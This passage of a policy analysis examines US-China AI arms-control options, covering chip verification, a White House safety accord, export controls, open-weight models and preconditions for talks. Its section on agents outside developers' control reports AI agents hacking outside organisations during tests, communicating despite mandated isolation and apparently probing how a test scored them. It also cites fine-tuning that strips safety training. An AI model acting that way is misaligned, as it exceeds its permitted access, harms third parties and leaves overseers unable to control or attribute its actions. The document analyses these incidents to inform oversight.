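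Before the pandemic the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000. That is an average of one visit per site every 20 years, although inspectors go far more often to plants that handle the riskiest chemicals. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so an agency of similar size could visit them all regularly.

The convention binds only the states that join it. The nuclear black market run by A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, showed how much damage private traders could do outside such agreements. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using suppliers on several continents. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The Malaysian company that made the parts said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police concluded that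 it had broken no law.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also keep track of sensitive materials, guard them, and control their export. All but about eight have sent in at least one report on what they have done. A committee uses these reports to fill in a table for each country, with more than 300 entries on its laws and procedures.

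An entry in the table can show that a law exists, but not whether customs officers enforce it. The committee cannot inspect anyone or punish a government that does nothing. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on strategic exports only in 2010, six years after the resolution required one. A similar resolution on AI chips could impose a duty on every country immediately, but customs services would need years to learn how to carry it out. Either the United States or China could veto such a resolution, so it is more likely to follow an agreement between them than to replace one.

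### What developers have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The accord was the government's second voluntary measure of the year. An executive order in June had created an optional review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

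The accord originally contained no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The dates below come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and the clauses come from the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

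| What the accord asks for | Date set in December | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and stop unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the announcement appeared |
| An internal team to test the controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team exists |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Who it is, and its access if the company publishes the terms |
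| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it met |
| Regular meetings between companies on safety standards | None | Any standards they publish |
| Possible laws or regulations later | None | Nothing yet |

The accord is not legally binding, and Connor Martin criticizes its wording in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin used to help run the US government committee that negotiates security agreements with companies involved in foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord uses the word "will" only in its promise to hold meetings. It says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers of control, and Martin objects that nobody could ever prove a company had broken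 such a sentence.

The accord's closing lines are somewhat firmer, adding that each company is committed to carrying out the controls and audits. The December dates also make a few promises testable. In January 2027, for example, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But a company could hire a respectable auditor and give it very little to look at. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly complains that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

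Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* add that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and attaches no consequences to a breach. In the deterrence model, a company caught breaching it would therefore lose close to nothing, apart from embarrassment. Martin doubts that the accord will change what companies do, because safety work competes for money with work that attracts customers. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion.

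The accord has no clause on chips, the size of training runs or the pace of progress, so even perfect compliance with it would be little evidence of compliance with a limit on AI development. The list of signatories is also poorly suited to a compute agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon rent out a large share of the world's AI computing, and AMD designs AI chips.

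### What governments can compel

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Commission can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

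The EU AI Act's requirements are close to the declarations and inspections that an international agreement would need, and the inspected company does not choose the experts who evaluate its models. But the Act allows developers to train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that only triggers extra duties. It exempts military and national security uses, and it mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. The Commission's power to evaluate models does not allow it to count chips in an American or Chinese data centre.

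American states have mostly chosen disclosure. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

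California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The European maximum is 3% of revenue, which would have been about $138 million for Anthropic that year. Neither fine is large compared with the gain from a decisive lead in AI, so these laws are better at getting information from companies that intend to comply than at deterring those that do not.

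Talks can begin before governments have bound developers. Most of the states that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet have laws to implement it, and trial inspections at willing companies helped negotiators write the rules. A standstill during talks, however, would take effect before the treaty, so a government that promised to halt large training runs would need either the legal power to stop its own companies or their agreement to stop. Negotiators could improve on the convention by requiring states to pass implementing laws before they join the final agreement. The convention let states join first and legislate afterwards, so some were members for decades without such laws.

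### Buyers and smugglers

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody observes most of the trade directly. The central estimate is close to the 145,000 chips that could complete the reference training run in 100 days. The smuggled chips went to many buyers and included different chip models, so no single project could have used them all, but smuggling has reached a scale that would matter to a treaty.

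This figure is different from the number of chips that researchers have failed to trace. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Untraced chips are not necessarily illegal. A chip can also be sold legally and leave the country later, which is why the resale market is a problem.

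Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others pass through server manufacturers, a few large distributors and many more small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. A seller cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald think that following the paperwork for every chip would be infeasible, so they suggest tracing a random sample, mainly to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

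The researchers give three of the ten checks in their study their highest rating for effectiveness: on-site inspections, random requests to return chips, and location checks based on how quickly a chip answers a message. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured detection rates. Exporters do not yet use the last two checks for export controls.

A criminal case shows how a smuggler might defeat an ordinary inspection. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to replace equipment they had already shipped. One defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of the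 company's representatives on arrival with those it submitted in advance, and test whether the machines run.

Under a system of random returns, the government would keep a register of chips and occasionally ask an owner to send a specific chip to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. If an owner has illegally sold 5% of a shipment, 60 random requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner has sold only 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 requests to reach the same chance.

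The returns would not disrupt data centres much. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. Administering the returns would be harder, because the United States has no central register of chip owners, embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and other governments would have to help if a register was to include chips resold abroad.

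Location checks are cheaper to run. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of servers. But a chip can respond only once it is installed and connected to a network, not while it is in transit or in a warehouse. Owners may also be able to distort the timing of the responses. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

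The American agency in charge of export controls has too few staff to do all this itself, even if Congress grants the $450 million that the administration requested for 2027. The study's proposal therefore relies heavily on exporters and accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors' independence will be in doubt, as it is for evaluators inside AI companies. The checks also leave a legal alternative to smuggling. American export rules do not yet regulate access to cloud computing, so a developer that cannot buy restricted chips may still be able to rent them in another country.

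An international agreement could use much of this equipment, but someone else would have to operate it. China would have its own reasons to want an accurate count of the world's chips, but it is unlikely to send chips to American embassies or accept readings from servers run by Nvidia. A joint register would need staff both governments trust.

Governments should start the chip register before talks, because every chip that goes missing now adds to the hidden stock that inspectors will have to find later. Millions of chips sold before the register began would still exist after three years, even if the world's supply doubled every year and they made up only an eighth of the total. A treaty's threshold does not rise as new chips are added. An agreement can bind buyers and resellers later through national laws. Ending smuggling altogether would be an unreasonable precondition, since no government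 could prove it had done so.

### Users of published models

A limit on training restricts what developers can make next, but it does not remove copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may already have downloaded. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but downloaded copies would remain on other people's computers.

People can also run and modify these models with far less hardware than developers needed to train them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits in the memory of sixteen H100s, which take up two servers. Inspectors are very unlikely to find every such pair of servers, since satellites can miss a site with a thousand chips.

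Modification can be even cheaper. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which eight H100s could perform in about a day and a half. That is less than a twentieth of 10²² FLOP, the lowest monitoring threshold in any of the proposed agreements. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from a model of that size for less than $200. Their result concerns an old model, but the basic problem remains. A developer's safeguards are only parameters and software, and whoever holds a copy can change both.

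How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In late September 2026, the best closed model scored 58 on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, said its leading open-weight model scored 46.3. Index points can't be converted precisely into months, and developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, so a small gap in scores may hide a larger gap in practical ability.

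If open-weight models were three months behind the frontier when a pause began, the public would already have models about as capable as the frontier models of three months earlier. The gap might close during the pause, because open-weight developers still below the training ceiling could continue up to it and publish the results while the frontier companies were paused.

Chinese companies make the highest-scoring open-weight models. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore require Beijing to restrain firms whose strategy depends on publishing their models, and Chinese rules on AI services may not cover publication. There are also good reasons to publish. Universities can study an open-weight model in ways that are impossible with a closed one, and countries without their own developers can run it without depending on a foreign company. Those countries would have less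 reason to join an agreement that banned publication outright.

An agreement can only limit the damage from models already in circulation. Governments can prepare defences against the most dangerous uses, and monitoring large data centres would still catch attempts to run a model on a huge scale. Future releases are easier to control because a developer has to decide to publish. Publication can't be undone, so a temporary halt on publishing the most capable models is one of the few commitments that might be worth seeking before talks. Governments could use training compute to define which models the halt covers, and lift it if the talks failed. Developers would keep their models but lose some time and customers.

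### Agents outside their developers' control

An AI agent cannot sign a treaty or stand trial, so the law has to apply to whoever develops or runs it. This works only if the developer knows what its agents are doing. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer not knowing this.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. According to its technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR's separate investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though they were supposed to work in isolation.

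Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Nautilus cites reporting by Axios that AI companies and security researchers are now investigating thousands of problematic incidents. That number could include many minor events, and companies that look harder will find more, so it does not measure how fast the problem is growing.

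Neither developer had meant to attack anyone, and METR judged that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. A foreign government under attack would not have known that. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, for at least nine days American officials could not have said accurately who was responsible. Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack, allowed it, or failed to notice it. Mediators face similar uncertainty when an armed group breaks a ceasefire, but the group's leaders usually know whether their own members did it.

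Reporting laws are less useful than their deadlines make them seem, because the time limit runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If the Hugging Face attack had counted as a critical safety incident under California's law, a developer that discovered it on 20 July would have had until 4 August to tell the state, more than three weeks after the attack began. The White House accord calls on companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, but sets no deadline for reporting such hacks.

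Agents could also break an agreement on compute directly, for example by starting a training run that their developer had not approved. The developer's declaration would then be false, even though it was made honestly. A treaty could address this by making each state responsible for what happens on the chips in its territory, regardless of intent. Network taps and power meters would record an unauthorised run just as they would a deliberate one. They would be much less useful against an attack like the one in July, because such an attack does not require an unusual amount of computing.

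An agreement can later require developers to contain their AI agents, test those controls, and report failures quickly. Governments should decide sooner whom to contact about incidents, because an incident during the negotiations could end the talks. They could agree beforehand to notify each other as soon as they suspect that an agent from their territory has attacked a foreign system. They could also require developers to keep records of their agents' activity on outside networks that the agents cannot alter. These measures would only limit the damage after an agent had escaped, but an accused government could check the records within hours.

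## Conditions set for AI talks by governments and experts

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, almost three years after their leaders first agreed to talk about the technology's risks. Neither government has announced entry conditions for the talks, so proposed conditions come mostly from experts and company executives.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

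At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi approved talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. China sent people from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

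The American and Chinese delegations wanted to discuss different things. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls on chips. China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to its public statement, quoted by RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the American side complained publicly about China's misuse of AI.

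In the attendees' accounts, China complained about Washington's chip controls but did not make lifting them a condition for discussing safety. A stronger version of the story has also circulated, in which China refused to discuss safety until the controls were lifted. Later evidence counts against that version. While the controls were still in force, the two governments agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

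Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Both accounts are American. The Korea Times' opinion column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise.

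### Three summits in 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* appeared.

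American officials hoped to hold at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington on 24 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. AI instead became one item in a trade meeting between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first dialogue on AI.

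At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed on the incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

It is unclear whether that meeting took place, unless the summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November counts as one. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of AI officials that month, though they may have held one quietly. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes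 linger*.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. Bessent said it covers any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations are major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Verification would be very hard even with a clear definition, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved.

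Both governments describe modest aims, none of which would limit how either country trains its models. Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and have a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, in the Chinese news agency's wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July Xi had also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing sees the chip controls.

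### What former officials and negotiators expect

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled two groups of experts before the September summit and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk. One group had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was working on AI safety in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries.

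Respondents rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that such talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the veterans of official talks rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

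The poll is good evidence of which topics former negotiators would try first, but weak evidence of the chances of success, because a rating on a five-point scale is not a probability. Averages from small groups are also imprecise. If ten people rate a topic and their scores typically vary by one point, the true average could be about 0.7 points higher or lower. The veterans can be expected to lean toward pessimism because they have sat through many failed talks, and the Track II experts toward optimism because they chose their work believing that talking was worthwhile. Respondents were also asked what governments should discuss, not what either government should have to do beforehand.

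Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has assessed AI risks for the US government, interviewed arms-control negotiators for their analysis, *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect an AI disaster that kills many people to push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal. The United States would then have to verify that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris says the technology to do that with confidence does not exist yet.

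In the US Senate, 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty, but presidents can make international agreements in other ways. The 1972 interim limits on American and Soviet missile launchers needed only ordinary majorities in Congress, and the 2015 Iran deal was not a treaty. However, a later president can leave such agreements more easily than a treaty, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

Other people with experience of these talks are also doubtful. Center thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI is unlikely and would seek cooperation on narrow security risks. *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report in which a former Trump administration official said there "isn't a deal to be had on AI". Many American sceptics have drawn on the same few encounters with Chinese officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Jiang Tianjiao, an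 expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, adds support from outside this group. Before the September summit, he told the Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that a joint working group was unlikely and might need "some accident or crisis".

Political judgements of this kind also go out of date quickly. On 11 May, the Los Angeles Times quoted Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, as saying that formal talks with China had "almost no support" among American policymakers. The American president agreed to such talks that month. Mehta may have been right when he spoke, but a forecast for the next several years would need to allow for similarly sudden changes.

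### The conditions on offer

The table compares the main proposals by who could meet them in late 2026, who could check, and who would give up most.

| Condition | Who could meet it now | Who could check | Who gives up most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Talk with no conditions** | Both governments | Nothing to check | A side that would otherwise act sooner |
| **Build confidence first** | Both governments | Each side, by seeing whether the other responds | The country with more incidents to report |
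| **Research verification together first** | Universities and willing companies | Experts from each side, by attacking the tools | A side that wants limits soon |
| **Declare compute and halt large training runs** | Neither government fully | Satellites and inspectors at large sites; nobody reliably at small ones | The leader if training stops; the follower if chip purchases stop |
| **Secure the laboratories** | Probably no company, against a capable state | Mainly the company's own government | Companies whose research slows down |
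| **Use chip supply as pressure** | The United States and its suppliers | Exporters and customs services, imperfectly | China and the companies that sell chips |
| **Sign nothing binding** | Everyone | Nothing to check | Countries that face the risks but have no say |

### Talks without conditions

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On this view, the talks are worth having even if they never produce an agreement. The Korea Times column similarly calls for each side to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for speeding up development. But Beijing may say little if it thinks Washington is using the talks to learn its weaknesses.

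Critics reply that China can use talks to stall. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, said the Trump administration should keep its expectations "clear-eyed". The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Kimmel accepts that either government might want to talk and do nothing, for example to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

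Delay is harmful only if talks stop a government from acting, and so far they have not. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China threatened countermeasures that week, but both leaders still attended the meeting and praised each other. The danger of delay would grow if Washington agreed to a standstill to keep the talks going.

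### Confidence-building first

Another option is to begin with small steps that show whether each side keeps its promises. The incident channel is the obvious candidate, but Kimmel warns, citing two examples, that political disputes can disable a channel just when governments need it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's crisis-line call to his counterpart. China had also suspended several dialogues the year before, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

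The two governments could agree to hold more ambitious talks only after both had used the channel. For example, each might have to answer every notification within a day for six months. Each could tell without inspectors whether the other had replied. A good record would show that the channel had competent staff, but not that a leader would let them answer during a crisis over Taiwan.

They would also have to agree on what to report. The American proposal covers "certain AI-related national security incidents", according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. If that category included attacks by escaped agents, the United States would probably have had more to report in 2026, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems carried out the best-known attacks. A rule that notification is not an admission of fault would make it easier to report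 honestly.

Publishing safety test results is another easy step. The Korea Times column reports that Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that only five of the country's ten leading developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year. Outsiders could easily see whether the others began to publish, but they could not tell from publication alone whether a developer had run the tests properly.

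Starting with a vague commitment could do more harm than having none, because it may lead to a new accusation that the governments have no way to settle. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

### Joint research before limits

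Twelve researchers from Chinese, American, British and other institutions published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how governments can turn broad goals, such as "We will develop AI responsibly", into specific claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre did no training in March".

The paper groups the ways of checking such claims into three types. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, proof-based verification on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips and buildings themselves. Shih and colleagues see the three as complementary and discuss how the countries could develop tools that both would trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more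 research, testing, and contact with officials and companies.

The best argument for doing this first is that each side has good reason to distrust a device the other designed alone. If Chinese and American engineers both try to break a network tap, each government gets its own evidence about the device's weaknesses. Harack and colleagues expect near-term research to improve the prospects of later agreements by lowering their cost and easing security concerns. The AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also want verification tools developed before limits are set. Laboratories could start meeting that request now by letting researchers test the tools on real clusters.

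However, officials have to start discussing an agreement before the verification tools are finished, because engineers need at least a rough idea of the agreement to build them. Some tools can check only one kind of claim, such as that a cluster did no training, so Amodo is asking governments and companies which claims matter most.

Joint work also carries risks. Engineers who learn how to defeat a tap could take that knowledge home. American export rules may restrict what engineers can share with Chinese colleagues, and working on old chips to avoid the problem would leave doubts about new ones. Governments could also use research as an excuse to wait, since no verification tool will be perfect. Setting a date for a joint test on a cluster of agreed size, and publishing the results whatever they are, would make such delay harder.

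The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that methods for keeping AI under human control are falling behind AI's capabilities, and that the two countries can help create time for them to catch up. It also asked for a joint statement from the presidents. Its argument about time is in tension with a plan to do years of research before setting any limits. If frontier development continues at full speed during that time, the research may produce tools for a kind of training that developers no longer use.

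### Declared compute and a standstill

The Plan A scenario goes much further, with agreements to declare compute and, by 2029, a pause in AI training. Kimmel doubts that China would accept, because Beijing may see the plan as a covert way to contain it and is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing to match the United States rather than negotiating from a weaker position.

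Who would lose from a standstill depends on which activities stop. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in the Economist. Suppose the United States could put 700,000 chips into training and China 100,000, all running at the H100 rate used for the reference run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. American developers could complete such a run in about three weeks, and Chinese developers in 145 days. A halt to runs of this size would therefore prevent about seventeen runs a year in the United States and two or three in China. Chinese developers still below the threshold could also use the halt to catch up to it.

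A freeze on chip purchases would have the opposite effect. If China's stock of chips would otherwise double every year while America's grew by half, America's seven-to-one lead would shrink to about three to one in three years. A freeze would preserve that lead, so Washington has an obvious reason to prefer it, and Beijing to prefer the first kind of standstill. They might compromise on a halt to the largest training runs, during which China could keep buying chips for monitored sites.

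Declaring data centres raises a different fear, that a rival could use the list to choose targets and see how large the gap is between the two sides. This is a particular problem for the weaker side, as it was for Khrushchev. Each country could start by listing only sites that satellites can already see, such as those above 10 megawatts. That would reveal less, and the other side could check the list against its own images. Smaller sites could be declared later, when inspectors and better tools might be available.

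A standstill would be easier to accept if it specified exactly what had to stop and expired after six months unless both sides renewed it, as Iran's did in 2013. Neither government could fully meet even that condition today, because Washington has not yet bound its own developers and nobody has a complete inventory of either country's chips.

### Securing the laboratories

The argument for securing laboratories before a pause is that once everyone stops training, stealing a finished model becomes one of the few ways left to get ahead. The Harris brothers treat espionage as part of the problem of slowing down. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of copying American competitors by systematically extracting data from them, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry called the practice, known as distillation, standard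 in the industry.

Distillation shows the limits of this condition. A developer that distils a model asks it a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't have to break into a laboratory. Better laboratory security does not prevent this unless the company also restricts who can use its products. Preventing theft of the model itself requires different defences. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the RAND Corporation, identifies 38 ways to steal a model and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

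A rival government cannot easily check whether a laboratory has reached that level, because it would learn how to break in from any realistic test. So this condition is more useful if each country imposes it on its own companies. The United States can protect American laboratories without China's consent, and doing so would reduce what China could gain by theft during a pause. But security built to keep out spies could also keep out inspectors. Companies should design a way in for inspectors at the same time, or the security will make the eventual agreement harder to verify.

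### Pressure through chip supply

Some people would use China's access to chips to bring it to an agreement, or to slow its AI development without one. Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and also advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China and cracking down on chip smuggling, distillation and remote access to data centres. Supporters of pressure can point to China's shortage of computing power and to the sanctions on Iran.

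Sanctions are useful in bargaining if the government that imposes them is willing to lift them. Suppose Beijing puts the harm from an agreement at 20 and the benefit of ending chip controls at 30. It should accept. But if it sees only an even chance that Washington would keep the controls lifted, the expected benefit falls to 15 and it should refuse. Beijing may put the chance lower than that, since the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. Bessent has also said that the military understanding does not affect the competition over AI, so China has little reason to expect that cooperation will get it more chips.

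A second problem with easing export controls is that China would get the equipment it needs to break the agreement, whereas Iran's sanctions relief provided oil money. Suppliers could reduce this risk by sending chips only to monitored sites and fitting them with verification features before delivery. Even then, the offer may be worth less to China than Americans assume. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy because they are building their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind.

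Pressure can also make safety proposals look insincere. Chinese state media denounced the slowdown Amodei proposed as a ploy to delay China's development, and his accompanying measures made the charge easy to believe. Kimmel wants to leave export controls to the economic talks, and the Korea Times column recommends keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest. The governments have instead put the AI dialogue inside their trade talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a dispute over tariffs or minerals could stop the AI talks too.

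### Leaving out a binding deal

The case against any binding deal is that it would restrain only the side that kept its word. If neither government can reliably detect a hidden training run, an honest party gives up an advantage in exchange for a promise the other side may break. The Korea Times column rejects a package deal on the related ground that governments should not use existential risks as bargaining chips. Both countries could instead take parallel steps at home and announce them separately, which Jiang considered more likely than joint measures. Either government could then drop a step if the other did not follow.

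That is a sensible way to handle risks that each country gains from reducing on its own, such as threats to its power grid. It helps much less in a race where each side fears the other's progress, because neither will slow down in response to a statement that the other can reverse the next day. It also leaves no one prepared for the emergency that the Harris brothers expect. If two presidents agreed after a disaster to stop training within days, they would immediately need inspectors, a list of sites and working devices. Someone who thinks a treaty is hopeless today can consistently support preparing all of these, as the brothers do when they urge Washington to get enforcement tools ready.

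Center's advice falls between these positions. He wants modest expectations, a way to "test, press and verify" China on whatever it agrees to, and continued American leadership in AI. Beijing would be reluctant to accept American leadership as a basis for common limits, but that leadership is compatible with narrow agreements on matters such as biological weapons.

### Admitting other states

A deal between two countries would need a way to bring in others, a problem the United States and the Soviet Union faced with nuclear weapons. About a hundred states signed the 1963 test ban within months, but China and France, which were building arsenals, refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later recognised only states that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India objected to this division and has never joined, and China and France did not join until 1992. Countries that are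 behind in AI may object in the same way to a ceiling set after the leaders have trained models near it.

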